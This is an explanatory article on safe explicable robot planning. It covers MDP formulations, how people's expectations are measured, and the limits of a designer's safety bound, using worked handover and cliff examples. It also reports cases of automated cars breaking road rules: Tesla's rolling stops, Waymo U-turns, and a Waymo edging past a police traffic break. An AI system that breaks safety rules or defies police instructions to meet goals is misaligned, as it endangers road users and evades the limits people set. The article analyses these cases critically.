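# Safe explicable planning: trading off the robot behaviour people expect against a safety bound

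## Two models of one robot, and when expected behaviour is unsafe

Explicable planning is a form of automated planning that chooses a robot's actions to match what the people around it expect. These expectations depend on people's beliefs about the robot and its surroundings. When those beliefs are wrong, a robot that does what people expect can hurt somebody. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) introduced a way to address this problem. The planner looks for the behaviour people expect most, but only among behaviours that stay within a safety limit the designer has set.

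The method compares the description of the robot that the planner takes as true with the one the observer has in mind. Only some differences between the two make the expected behaviour dangerous. Others just make it slow, and in a few cases the observer's description is the correct one.

### Markov decision processes

Hanni and colleagues write the robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of acting step by step when results depend partly on chance. An MDP has five parts, M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩:

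- S is the set of states, the situations the robot can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to it.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function. It attaches a number to each step, positive for progress on the task and negative for costs and damage.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that comes t steps from now counts for γ^t of its face value.

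A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the robot an action for every state. The return of a policy from a state s is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it earns from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward of the first step, r₁ is that of the second, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. An optimal policy has the highest possible return.

The 2024 paper opens with a scenario in which a robot arm has to hand a box to a person at a table. It can put the box down at spot A, close to her, or at spot B, further away. A cup of water stands near A, and there is a small risk that the arm will knock it over. The paper gives no numbers for this scenario, so the ones here are only illustrative. Lifting the box has a reward of −1. Putting it down on the next step has a reward of 20 at A and 15 at B. At A, the arm has a 5 per cent chance of tipping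 the cup, and if the cup is full, the spill can cause an electric shock, which has a reward of −200. The discount factor is 0.9.

With a full cup, going to A has a return of −1 + 0.9 × (20 − 0.05 × 200) = 8. Going to B has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 15 = 12.5, so B is optimal. With an empty cup, a spill carries no penalty, so the return of going to A rises to −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 and A is optimal.

### The robot's model and the human's model

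Now suppose the cup is full but the person cannot see that, so she thinks it is empty and expects the box at A. This situation involves two MDPs. The robot's model, M_R, contains the transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor that the planner takes as true. The human's model, M_R^H, is what the person believes the robot's model to be. Hanni and colleagues assume the two models have the same states and actions but may differ in everything else.

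| Policy | Return in the robot's model (cup full) | Return in the human's model (cup empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box at A | 8 | 17 |
| Box at B | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The "human's model" is the human's understanding of the robot, not a model of the human, her abilities or what she would do in the robot's place. For example, a robot car's passenger may drive fast herself but still expect the car to drive slowly.

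Explicability is how closely the robot's behaviour matches what the observer expects. It can be scored in several ways. Hanni and colleagues use the return in the human's model, because they assume the observer expects the robot to do whatever would be best if her beliefs were true. By this measure, A is the more explicable choice, with a score of 17.

Explicability is closely related to predictability. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines behaviour as explicable if it fits one of the plans the human expects, and as predictable if it also reduces the number of ways she thinks the robot might continue. If she would accept either of two routes to the door, a robot on either route is explicable, but to be predictable it must take an early step that belongs to only one of them.

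All of this assumes that the planner has both models and that the robot's model is correct. In practice, an expert might write down the human's model, or the designers might learn it from people's feedback. Some of the cases below give reason to doubt the robot's model.

### The first explicable planners

The idea goes back to Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*. Their opening example is a robot that has to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights, or go and stand in front of the window. Standing in front of the window may well use the least battery power, and nobody would expect it. They proposed to look for the plan π that minimises

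cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H)

where π_H is the plan the human anticipates, dist measures how far apart the two plans are, and α is a weight that sets how much the difference matters. (Later papers write the weight as λ and call it the reconciliation factor.) The human's model is hidden from the robot, so they trained a statistical model on people's judgements of plans and used it to estimate the distance.

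They tested the method on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones, so the plan that took the least effort could seem roundabout to anyone watching. Thirteen people rated how comprehensible the plans for eight towers were on a scale of 1 to 10. Plans from the planner that minimised only effort averaged 6.92, and those from the explicable planner averaged 9.65. The extra work seems to have been modest. In a simulated rover task, steering the planner by predictability, which also raised explicability, lengthened plans of 22 to 24 steps by an average of 0.1 to 2.6 steps.

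Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, assumed that the human's model is known and written in the same form as the robot's. Their planner also minimises plan cost plus distance from the expected plan. They argued that the robot cannot simply plan with the human's model, because the plan a person expects may be impossible for the robot or have far too high a cost. The expected plan can therefore only serve as a guide. Where these early papers mention safety, they associate it with meeting people's expectations, and the danger they describe is a robot that surprises people.

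Suppose we score each policy in the table by its return in the robot's model plus λ times its return in the human's model. Spot A scores 8 + 17λ and spot B scores 12.5 + 12.5λ, so A wins when λ is larger than 1. A designer couldn't tell from the weight alone that this is where the robot begins to risk electric shocks. The threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards, and making those in the human's model ten times larger lowers it to 0.1. Hanni and colleagues object that cost and explicability are on different scales, that the weight between them is tuned by hand, and that no bound limits how much the robot may lose in the model taken as true. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, which extends the approach to robots that learn by trial and error, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) likewise point out that task performance is not guaranteed with any weight above zero on explicability, especially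 when the weight is high.

The complaint is slightly too strong as a description of earlier work. The search algorithm of Kulkarni and colleagues takes a maximum cost as an input and drops any plan that exceeds it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest picking the most explicable plan from candidates within a certain cost of the best one. Such caps limit the loss, but neither paper treats them as a safety device. In their tests of a simulated car, Kulkarni and colleagues set the cap high so that the search would reach the most explicable plans. The 2024 paper adds the limit to the problem definition itself, in a setting where outcomes depend on chance, and calls the policies that respect it safe.

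### Hazards and limits the observer cannot see

The water cup example is the simplest case of expected behaviour being unsafe. The person isn't careless, and she wants what the robot's designers want. But she doesn't know one fact, and because of it an otherwise harmless slip of the arm can cause a shock.

Hanni and colleagues also ran a version of this on a real robot, with an observer who misunderstands how the robot works. The robot helps to lay a dining table and has to fetch a napkin. The user does not know how the joints restrict the arm. She thinks it can reach anywhere within arm's length, so she expects the napkin beside her plate. But a vase of water stands in the way, and the arm may knock it over when reaching past. The robot's optimal policy leaves the napkin next to the vase, further from her. The user can see the vase, but her model has the wrong transition probabilities because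 it assumes the arm will always reach past the vase without knocking it over.

### Different aims

In the motorway example of Hanni and colleagues, the passenger may have all the facts right. A self-driving car has to join fast traffic. Its designers reward it for saving energy, which means braking and accelerating as little as possible, while the passenger cares more about travel time. She expects the car to merge as fast as it can, which may take sudden, harsh acceleration or braking if the cars in front and behind are very close. Under its own reward, the car would do best to slow down, wait for a wide gap and merge smoothly. The safe and explicable compromise is to speed up and slow down in search of a moderate gap, without waiting too long.

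The two models here have different reward functions, so more information about the traffic would not make them agree. The safety rule, a minimum distance to the cars in front and behind, is a third concern, separate from the passenger's time and the car's energy. A limit on wasted energy would prevent a near miss only by chance. The 2025 paper therefore puts separate limits on safety costs, whereas the 2024 paper relies on the robot's overall return falling when something dangerous happens.

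### Habits that break a rule

On public roads, the driving people expect differs greatly from what the rules allow, and two companies have built cars that break some rules to meet those expectations.

In October 2020 Tesla released a version of "Full Self-Driving (Beta)", its driver-assistance system, that included a "rolling stop". Many drivers do the same at a quiet junction, slowing down at the stop sign without quite halting. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla's filing with the US road-safety regulator, a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if it met seven conditions. These included that the driver had enabled the feature, the car detected no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla met the regulator twice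 in January 2022 and decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars and disabled the feature through a software update. A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas in which incomplete stops were again among the regulator's examples of unsafe behaviour at junctions.

Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths connected with the rolling stop, though according to the filing, entering such a junction without a full stop may increase the risk of collision. In an MDP, a rolling stop at an empty junction might barely reduce expected return, in which case a limit on lost return would allow it. But the law forbids the act itself, whatever the average outcome. The recall is therefore good evidence that an ordinary human habit can break a safety rule, but much weaker evidence that matching the habit did any harm.

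Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, moved in the same direction in 2025. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) described Waymo cars starting to roll at a crossing once a pedestrian had nearly cleared it, which most human drivers do although it is technically against the rules. In December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that police in San Bruno, California, had pulled over a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. It also included a resident's secondhand account of a rolling stop, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also pointed out that road rules can conflict: a car stuck behind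 a parked delivery truck must either obstruct traffic or cross a double yellow line, and a human driver crosses the line.

Waymo also says it wants its cars to blend in and be more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. Explicable planning rests on the same argument. But driving like a human is different from doing what people expect of a robot. One of Bindley's witnesses had learned to expect a timid car, and was caught off guard when a Waymo began to accelerate just after he had walked past the front of it on a crossing. A regular passenger, however, liked the change and began to take Waymos downtown. Safe explicable planning uses a single human's model, but a street has many observers, whose models differ and go out of date with each software update.

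It is hard to tell from what the company has published whether the assertive cars are more dangerous. Bindley quotes the company's figure of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers, but that figure does not separate the new driving style from the earlier, more polite one.

A robot can also speed without copying a human habit. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports tests by a Belgian mobility organisation in which Tesla's system broke the limit in 55 per cent of the 30 km/h zones it drove through, at an average of 44 km/h. In 90 per cent of those zones the screen displayed the wrong limit, sometimes moments after the system had read the sign correctly. The software was more likely working with the wrong limit than imitating impatient human drivers.

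### Observers who are too cautious

People also overestimate danger. In one of Hanni and colleagues' simulated worlds, a robot has to travel along a cliff to reach a goal. It can walk the edge without slipping, but the observer believes it may slip, especially on the rough ground near the drop, and expects it to stay as far from the edge as possible. In another, a robot collects gold coins in a cave and leaves while a monster, the wumpus, moves towards it. The robot earns 30 points for each coin and 100 for getting out, and loses 100 if it meets the wumpus. It always moves where it intends to, but the observer thinks its moves sometimes go astray, which makes any approach to the wumpus look reckless. Under the optimal policy, the robot picks up two coins close to the wumpus, whereas the observer expects it to keep its distance, take one coin and leave.

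Kulkarni and colleagues give a driving example. An automated car with superior sensing and steering might change lanes in a few sharp, exact movements. A passenger who assumes the car drives only as well as she does would call that reckless. She expects a gradual lane change, which is slower but safe.

In all these cases the expected behaviour is safe but lowers the robot's return, so a limit on lost return protects efficiency. The cliff and the cave are the only simulated worlds in the 2024 paper, so only the experiment with the vase tests the case that motivates the method, where the expected act is dangerous. The paper counts a policy as safe when its return in the robot's model stays near the best possible, so a long detour and a spilt cup can fail the same test for different reasons.

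Sometimes the cautious observer is right. Kulkarni and colleagues had a delivery robot carry drinks, parcels and electronic devices on a tray. The lowest-cost plan put the drink and the device on the tray together, but people expected separate trips because a cup can tip over onto electronics. In the tests, the explicable plans always cost more than the lowest-cost ones, and people gave the lowest ratings to plans in which the robot stacked cups on top of devices. The risk of a spill was real, and the robot's costs evidently did not reflect it properly. If a safety bound computed from those costs were tightened far enough, it would forbid the separate trips and permit only the plan that carries the drink and the device together.

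### When surprise is the danger

The founding papers had good reason to associate safety with expected behaviour. In the preprint of the 2017 paper, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) gave their room-darkening robot a third option, breaking the light bulbs. That could be the optimal plan for a robot that has trouble moving about, but any ordinary person's expectations would rule it out. The published version adds that unexpected robot behaviour carries high risks in places where people work close to robots, such as an assembly warehouse.

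Some of the harm is to people's sense of safety. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that a robot that never causes a physical hazard can still feel unsafe to someone who could not predict how it would respond to a command. The harm can also be physical. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a TechCrunch investigation of September 2026, based on US workplace-injury records, which found dozens of injuries among people test-driving automated cars for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that was not there. These records cover injuries to people inside the cars, such as neck injuries from hard stops. They do not cover the drivers behind, whom more expected braking would chiefly protect.

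In principle, the robot's model could include this kind of danger. If drivers run into cars that stop for no apparent reason, the robot's transition probabilities should reflect that risk, and an optimal policy would then avoid needless surprises. Safety would come from the robot's own model, and explicability would add comfort and trust. But the designer must be able to predict how people react to being startled. Without those predictions, the planner has to rely on matching people's expectations instead.

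It also requires the robot's model to contain what everyone else on the road knows. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway so that workers could clear debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a driverless Waymo edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars until officers swerved across to close it. Every other driver stayed put. Hogan recounts in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned the company's cars from the state's freeways that month, partly because of this incident. If we treat the car as a planner of the kind described here, going for the gap was presumably its best plan, and so would have met any safety bound computed from its own model.

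## How a planner measures what people expect

A planner needs a numerical measure of explicability to weigh it against other goals. Researchers have tried three kinds. The first is the distance between the robot's plan and the plan a person expects. The second compares how likely each course of events is under the robot's policy with how likely the person thinks it is. The third, used in safe explicable planning, is the return of the robot's behaviour in the human's model. These measures can rank the same behaviours differently, and all of them depend on a guess about how people form expectations.

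### Distance between plans

Kulkarni and colleagues assume that a person expects the plans that would cost least if her model of the robot were true. For any plan the robot might carry out, they pick the closest of these expected plans and compute three distances, each between 0 and 1:

- Action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans.
- Causal link distance compares the links between actions, where one action brings about something the next one needs. Picking up a cup, for example, makes it possible to put it down.
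- State sequence distance compares the situations the two plans pass through, step by step. Extra steps in the longer plan count as complete mismatches.

If P and Q are the sets of actions in two plans, the action distance between the plans is 1 − |P ∩ Q| / |P ∪ Q|. In the handover example, the plans "lift, put down at A" and "lift, put down at B" share one action out of three, so they are 0.67 apart. This distance ignores order. A car that changes lanes and then switches on its indicator performs the same actions as one that indicates first, so the action distance between them is zero, but the state sequence distance is greater than zero.

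To find out how much each distance matters to people, the researchers asked volunteers to mark every action in a plan as explicable or not, and scored the plan by the share of actions marked explicable. They then fitted a regression that predicts this score from the three distances. Given a plan and the human's model, the planner uses the regression to estimate how people would score the plan.

In the delivery-robot study, an expert wrote both the robot's model and the human's model. Two people scored each training plan, which produced 40 samples. (The paper also mentions 20 plans for each of 13 problems, but 40 samples with two scorers per plan means 20 plans in total.) The best regression, a random forest, explained 75 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 31 per cent for a simple linear regression. The paper presents these figures as goodness of fit after training, so they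 may overstate how well the regressions predict scores for new plans.

Nine people then marked plans for eight new problems. They scored the explicable plans higher than the lowest-cost plans, although the paper shows the scores only in a chart. The result is encouraging but a little circular, because the expert had assigned a high cost, in the human's model, to carrying a cup and a device on the same tray, and the volunteers agreed. The study therefore mostly confirms that the expert guessed well about one kind of mistake. The simulated car experiment gave broader support, with 159 training samples and higher scores for the explicable plan in all 13 test problems.

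Plan distance works best when the robot knows what each action will do. If outcomes depend on chance, a policy can produce many sequences of events, so there is no single plan to compare with the expected one.

### Divergence between trajectories

Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, compare all the possible sequences at once. A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions. The robot's policy and its true surroundings give each trajectory a probability p_R(τ), and the person's beliefs and expectations give it another, p_H(τ). The explicability score is the negative Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

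−D_KL(p_R ‖ p_H) = −E[ log p_R(τ) − log p_H(τ) ]

The average E is over the trajectories the robot actually produces. The score is zero if the two distributions match exactly and negative otherwise.

Suppose the person thinks the robot has a 90 per cent chance of putting the box at A and a 10 per cent chance of putting it at B. Leaving the cup aside, a robot that always chooses B scores log 0.1 = −2.30, and one that always chooses A scores log 0.9 = −0.11. A robot that chooses A nine times out of ten scores zero, the best possible. Gong and Zhang wanted the robot to do each thing as often as the person expects, so they considered but rejected using only the probability of a trajectory in the human's model. People probably would not notice the difference, because someone who watches a single handover cannot tell whether the robot would have chosen B on another day.

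A trajectory's probability depends on the robot's choices and on how the world responds to them. A robot can therefore choose the action the person expects and still score badly because it slips in a way she thought very unlikely. This gives it a reason to avoid places where her beliefs about the surroundings are wrong. The formula also slightly favours places where outcomes are more random, because the robot's choices matter less there and are less likely to make its trajectory differ from the expected one. A designer who cares about safety may well not want the robot to favour such places.

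Gong and Zhang tried the method in a simulated car on a sleety road, where the car in front slows down abruptly. They told participants about the sleet, but 12 out of 14 still expected the brakes to work well. The researchers then trained three drivers:

| What the driver learned from | What it did | Average rating out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designers' reward only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 |
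| People's expectations only | Braked, stayed in lane and got dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Both | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 |

Eleven new participants rated which driving they preferred. Their ratings support the compromise but don't show that the divergence measures what people expect. The simulated navigation tasks don't show this either. A negated divergence cannot be above zero, but the published explicability scores reach about 95 and closely follow the robot's returns, so they seem to include the reward itself.

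### Return in the human's model

Safe explicable planning scores a policy by its return in the human's model, so it needs neither ratings nor a distribution over trajectories. The score can be used when actions have random outcomes, and it is calculated the same way in the robot's model and the human's. But the planner needs the person's full beliefs, including her transition probabilities and rewards. Hanni and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that the 2024 method assumes these are already known.

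Because the calculation uses the user's transition probabilities, the score reflects what she thinks the policy would lead to. In the napkin example, reaching past the vase keeps its full score even if the real arm knocks the vase over in front of her. The KL divergence would penalise that as a surprise. In safe explicable planning, only the limit on the return in the robot's model can rule out this action.

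### Is the observer rational?

Using the return in this way assumes that the observer is rational and expects a policy more the higher its return in her model. Persiani and Hellström make a similar assumption in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, noting that rational plans count as predictable only if observers regard rational actions as predictable.

A robot can carry a tray round either side of a table. In the human's model, going left has a return of 17 and going right, which is slightly longer, has a return of 16.9. By the return measure, the two routes are almost equally explicable, which is correct if the person has no particular route in mind. But if the robot has gone left every day for a month, she will expect it on the left and may step into its path if it goes right. Her expectation comes from habit, not from which route is best for the robot, so the return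 doesn't reflect it.

Plan distance has the opposite fault here. It counts only the optimal plan as expected, so the right-hand route scores badly even if the person would accept either route. The designer could fix the return measure by adding to the human's model a reward for keeping left. But they would first have to know about the habit, and the expectation would then come from that knowledge rather than from the rational-observer assumption.

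It is also hard to know what a given difference in return means. A common way to relax the assumption is to treat people as noisily rational, so that they usually expect the better option but not always. In the handover example, A has a return of 17 in the human's model and B has 12.5. If those are the only options, a standard formula gives the probability that she expects A as

1 / (1 + e^(−4.5β))

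where β sets how reliably she favours the better option. With β = 1 the probability is 99 per cent, and with β = 0.1 it is 61 per cent. The returns alone cannot tell us which is right. This matters less in safe explicable planning than in a weighted sum. Once the limit has ruled out some policies, the planner only has to pick the highest scorer among the rest, and A scores higher than B whatever β is.

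Even a model that treats people as noisily rational may overestimate how much they calculate. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, observe that almost all the work they survey assumes perfectly rational observers, and suggest modelling people who look only a limited number of steps ahead. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead would see no reason for a detour that pays off at step twenty.

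In the same survey, explicability and predictability both assume that the observer knows the robot's goal, whereas legible behaviour helps an observer who doesn't know the goal work out which of several it is. For example, if a robot could be heading for any of three doors, turning early towards the right one is legible. A robot can have one of these qualities without the others. If it begins with a strange detour, it is inexplicable, but it is predictable from then on if only one route remains. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines legibility through the probability the observer gives to the robot's real goal, and predictability through the probability she gives to the way it finishes. Behaviour with a high return in the human's model can still be illegible or unpredictable.

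### Where the human's model comes from

The simplest source of information about what people expect is an expert. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that factories and households often have norms for how to do a task, which an expert can write down as a model. For their simulated car, they asked 20 licensed drivers instead. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, so the researchers included that in the human's model. The drivers split almost evenly on two of the eight questions, including whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. The researchers left both out of the model.

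Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that models learned from a crowd are much use with an individual. A planner can reasonably assume that everyone expects a short path for simple movement, but people's expectations about whole tasks, such as how to lay a table, vary far more.

Gong and Zhang learn from comparisons. They show someone two clips of the robot's behaviour and ask which is more expected. A function u gives a score to each step, and U₁ and U₂ are the total scores of the two clips. The chance that the person picks the first clip is

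e^(U₁) / (e^(U₁) + e^(U₂))

so a clip that scores one point more should win about 73 per cent of the time. The program adjusts u until these predictions fit the answers, and chooses further pairs where it is least certain.

The question is about what people expect, which may differ from what they prefer. A passenger might expect a delivery van to double-park and still wish it wouldn't. The learned function also combines what the person thinks the robot will do with what she thinks will happen when it does. That is enough to compute the KL divergence, but computing the return in the human's model requires separate transition probabilities and rewards, which the function doesn't supply. Gong and Zhang consider learning both possible but impractical for large problems. They also cite earlier work in which assuming that the person's beliefs were correct, and inferring only her rewards, led to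 the opposite of what she wanted. For example, a passenger who wants the car to brake on ice, because she thinks the tyres will grip, would appear to want it to skid.

A designer could also have a language model answer these questions instead of people. This would be cheaper, but someone would still have to check the model's answers against the expectations of the people who will watch the robot.

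Expectations may also depend on what the robot looks like. The expert in the delivery study based the human's model on what people usually expect from robots of a similar build. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots: a wheeled machine with a gripper, a small humanoid, or an android that closely resembles a woman. The participants wrote how they would expect the robot to explain various chores. The share of explanations that credited the robot with thoughts, wishes or perception was 64 per cent for the wheeled machine, 72 per cent for the small humanoid and 74 per cent for the android.

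The correlation with human-likeness was weak (0.176), and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They also studied the explanations people expect, which may differ from the actions people expect. The result still gives some reason for caution about reusing a human's model when the same software is moved to a different body.

### Expectations that change while people watch

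Safe explicable planning assumes that a person has one fixed model of the robot, but people learn from what they see. If a robot that everyone thought could only walk flies, they will expect it to fly the next time that would help. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) therefore starts from a set of models the person might have, each with a probability. After every action, the planner predicts how the person will revise those probabilities. It scores the next action by how likely the person is to expect it at that point, and averages the scores over the plan.

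In one test, a taxi had to fetch four guests, and guests who lived further away paid double. Sixty participants were told that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but the traffic was heavy. Each participant watched one of three schedules, with 20 people per schedule, and said after each pick-up what they thought the traffic was like.

| Plan | Payoff | Explicability score, allowing for changing beliefs |
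| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal for the taxi | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable, assuming beliefs stay fixed | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Explicable, allowing for changing beliefs | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The fixed-belief plan collected all the distant guests, as people would expect in light traffic, and lost money. The plan that allowed for changing beliefs fetched one distant guest and then three nearby ones. People watching it came to realise that traffic was heavy, and the short trips then made sense. The explicability scores come from the researchers' own model of the observer, so people's beliefs about the traffic are more direct evidence. Results from a workload questionnaire also favoured the changing-belief plan, clearly over the optimal plan but only weakly over the fixed-belief one (p = 0.06).

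The fixed-belief plan also left people thinking that traffic was light, which is worrying for a robot working near hazards. A robot that acts as if an observer's mistaken belief were true gives her more evidence for it. If the handover robot puts the box at A and happens to miss the full cup, it looks as if the cup was never a problem. Observation will not correct every belief, though. Gong and Zhang assume that expectations stay the same when they come from a lasting bias, and their participants expected good braking despite knowing about the sleet. When people merely lack information, a planner can inform them through its behaviour or through an explanation.

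### Errors in the human's model and in the robot's

A planner will rarely have the human's model exactly right. In safe explicable planning, such errors make the behaviour less expected but not less safe by the designer's standard, because the safety limit applies to the return in the robot's model, which is calculated without using people's beliefs.

The handover example can be extended with a spot C between A and B. Putting the box there has a reward of 18 and a 2 per cent chance of tipping the cup. In this version, the designer requires a return of at least 10 in the robot's model.

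| Spot | Return if the cup is full | Return if the cup is empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 17 |
| C | 11.6 | 15.2 |
| B | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The cup is full, but the person thinks it is empty. The limit rules out A, and she would expect C more than B, so the planner should choose C. If the planner wrongly assumes she knows the cup is full, it will choose B, which has a return of 12.5 in her actual model, compared with 15.2 for C. She will expect that handover less, but the robot still meets the limit. No mistake about her beliefs could make this planner choose A, whereas a planner that used a weighted sum could put the box there if it overestimated how much she expects A.

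An error in the robot's model is far more serious. If the robot's camera misreads the full cup as empty, the planner calculates a return of 17 for A, well above the limit. The person also expects A, so the planner chooses it. The true return is 8, and there is a 5 per cent chance of a spill that could cause a shock. A smaller error can have the same result. If the planner correctly models the cup as full but puts the chance of tipping it at 2 per cent instead of 5, it calculates a return of 13.4 for A, which still passes the limit.

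The person might be right. She may have filled the cup herself and expect the robot to keep well away from it. Her expectation would favour B, but only because B would be more explicable. The planner cannot treat her disagreement as evidence that its own model is wrong. A strict enough limit would even rule out B, just as it could forbid the delivery robot's separate trips.

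## The designer's safety bound and what it guarantees

In the last version of the handover example, the designer required a return of at least 10 in the robot's model. Hanni and colleagues write such a limit as a fraction of the best return available. The designer chooses a number δ, greater than 0 and at most 1, and a policy π is feasible if

V^π(s) ≥ δ · V*(s) in every state s

Here V*(s) is the best return any policy can get from state s, and both returns are calculated using the robot's model. The paper calls every feasible policy safe.

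With a full cup the best return is 12.5, so a minimum of 10 means δ = 0.8. Spot A gives 64 per cent of the best return and spot C gives 93 per cent, so C passes and A fails. If the designer raises δ to 0.95, only B passes. If they lower it to 0.6, A also passes, although it has a 5 per cent chance of tipping a full cup. At δ = 1 the robot must act optimally in its own model, and people's expectations can only decide between equally good options.

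The rule covers every state because the robot may start from any of them. The limit therefore also holds at every later step. A limit on the return from the starting state alone would be much weaker. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 200 thirty steps away lowers the starting return by only about 8.5, so a policy that leads to it could still pass. Under the every-state rule, the policy must also pass just before the loss, when it counts in full. Similarly, if the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching some state, reckless behaviour there barely changes the return from the start, but it does change the return from that state.

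### Setting δ

Hanni and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the designer's experience, but they work through one estimate. In the small cliff world, the reward is −1 for each step, 100 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling. Ignoring discounting, walking along the edge has a return of 94, and the longest detour that still reaches the goal has a return of 90. Falling would be far worse than either, so they suggest setting the bound at the longest harmless detour, which gives δ = 90/94 = 0.957, subject to adjustment.

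The two returns in this example are correct only if every move succeeds, but in the appendix each move has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the robot where it is. With that chance included, the expected returns are about 93.3 and 88.9, and their ratio is 0.952. A bound of 0.957 would therefore narrowly exclude the detour that the designer used to set it.

A bigger problem is that the method relies on a gap in return between harmless and harmful behaviour, which exists between outcomes but not between policies. If a robot walks along the edge and falls one time in fifty, its expected return is about 0.98 × 94 − 0.02 × 103, or 90. The longest detour has the same return, so a bound that allows the detour also allows the walk along the edge.

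### How much harm a given δ allows

Take a task with reward G for success and a loss C if the robot does harm, which also ends the task. The best policy succeeds every time, so its return is G. A policy that does harm with probability p has a return of (1 − p)G − pC. Ignoring discounting, it meets the bound as long as

p ≤ (1 − δ)G / (G + C)

| Reward for success, G | Loss from harm, C | Chance of harm allowed at δ = 0.9 |
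| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.1% |

A 5 per cent chance per task is high. A robot that lays twenty tables a week could have an average of one accident a week and still meet the designer's safety bound. In the last row, the harm is as bad as in the first, but the robot is allowed to cause it nearly twice as often because the task is worth more. That may be right for some tasks, such as pulling someone out of a fire, but few designers who set δ = 0.9 would realise they had agreed to it.

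The designer can tighten the limit by raising C. To limit the chance of harm to 1 in 10,000 with δ = 0.9 and G = 100, they would need C = 99,900. The designer has then chosen C to produce the risk they want, so it no longer measures how bad the harm is. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) warns that shaping costs in this way can turn into "cost function hacking" and make a robot behave irrationally.

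The formula also assumes that the best policy does no harm, which the bound does not require. Suppose the reward for putting the box at A were 30 instead of 20. With the cup full, A would then have a return of −1 + 0.9 × (30 − 0.05 × 200) = 17, compared with 12.5 for B. The optimal policy would put the box at A, with a 5 per cent chance of a shock, and any δ above 0.74 would rule out B, the only spot with no risk. As with the delivery robot's tray, a tighter bound protects people only if the rewards already give harm enough weight.

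### Negative returns and the choice of zero

Suppose the best return from some state is −10. With δ = 0.9, the rule requires a return of at least −9 from that state, which no policy can reach. Because the rule applies in every state, one such state leaves the planner with no feasible policy.

Negative returns are common. Designers often give a navigation task a reward of −1 per step and nothing at the goal, so every return is negative until the robot arrives. Raising C can also make returns negative. With C = 99,900, the best return is about −100 in a state where even the best action has a 0.2 per cent chance of harm. The search methods in the 2024 paper start from the optimal policy on the grounds that it must meet the bound, which is true only if no state has a negative best return. In the cliff worlds and at the dining table, the large positive rewards for finishing the task keep the best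 return from being negative in ordinary states.

The fraction also depends on where the designer sets the zero point for returns. Raising the goal reward in the small cliff world from 100 to 200 leaves the cliff unchanged but adds 100 to the return of both routes. The detour still returns 4 points less than the edge route, but the ratio rises from 90/94 (0.957) to 190/194 (0.979). At δ = 0.957, the robot could give up 4 points before the change and 8.3 after it, enough for about twice as many extra steps.

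One fix is to require the loss, V*(s) − V^π(s), to be at most some fixed amount. This works with negative returns, and adding a constant to every return makes no difference. But the limit then depends on the scale of the rewards, which δ does not. Another fix is to measure both returns from a baseline, such as the return of standing still. If standing still has a return of −20 and the best policy has a return of −10, then δ = 0.9 requires 90 per cent of the improvement, or a return of at least −11. But the designer has to find a baseline that makes sense in every state, and standing still does not make sense on a motorway. Hanni and colleagues adopt neither fix.

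### The dining-table trial

The robot in the napkin experiment was a Kinova MOVO, which has two arms on a wheeled base. It had to fetch a napkin from a side table for a user who expected it next to her plate. The researchers described the situation with three variables:

- The napkin is on the side table, in the gripper, next to the vase or next to the plate.
- The vase is near the robot, further away or knocked over.
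- The robot is at the side table or close to the user.

For the movements themselves they used arm trajectories generated in advance.

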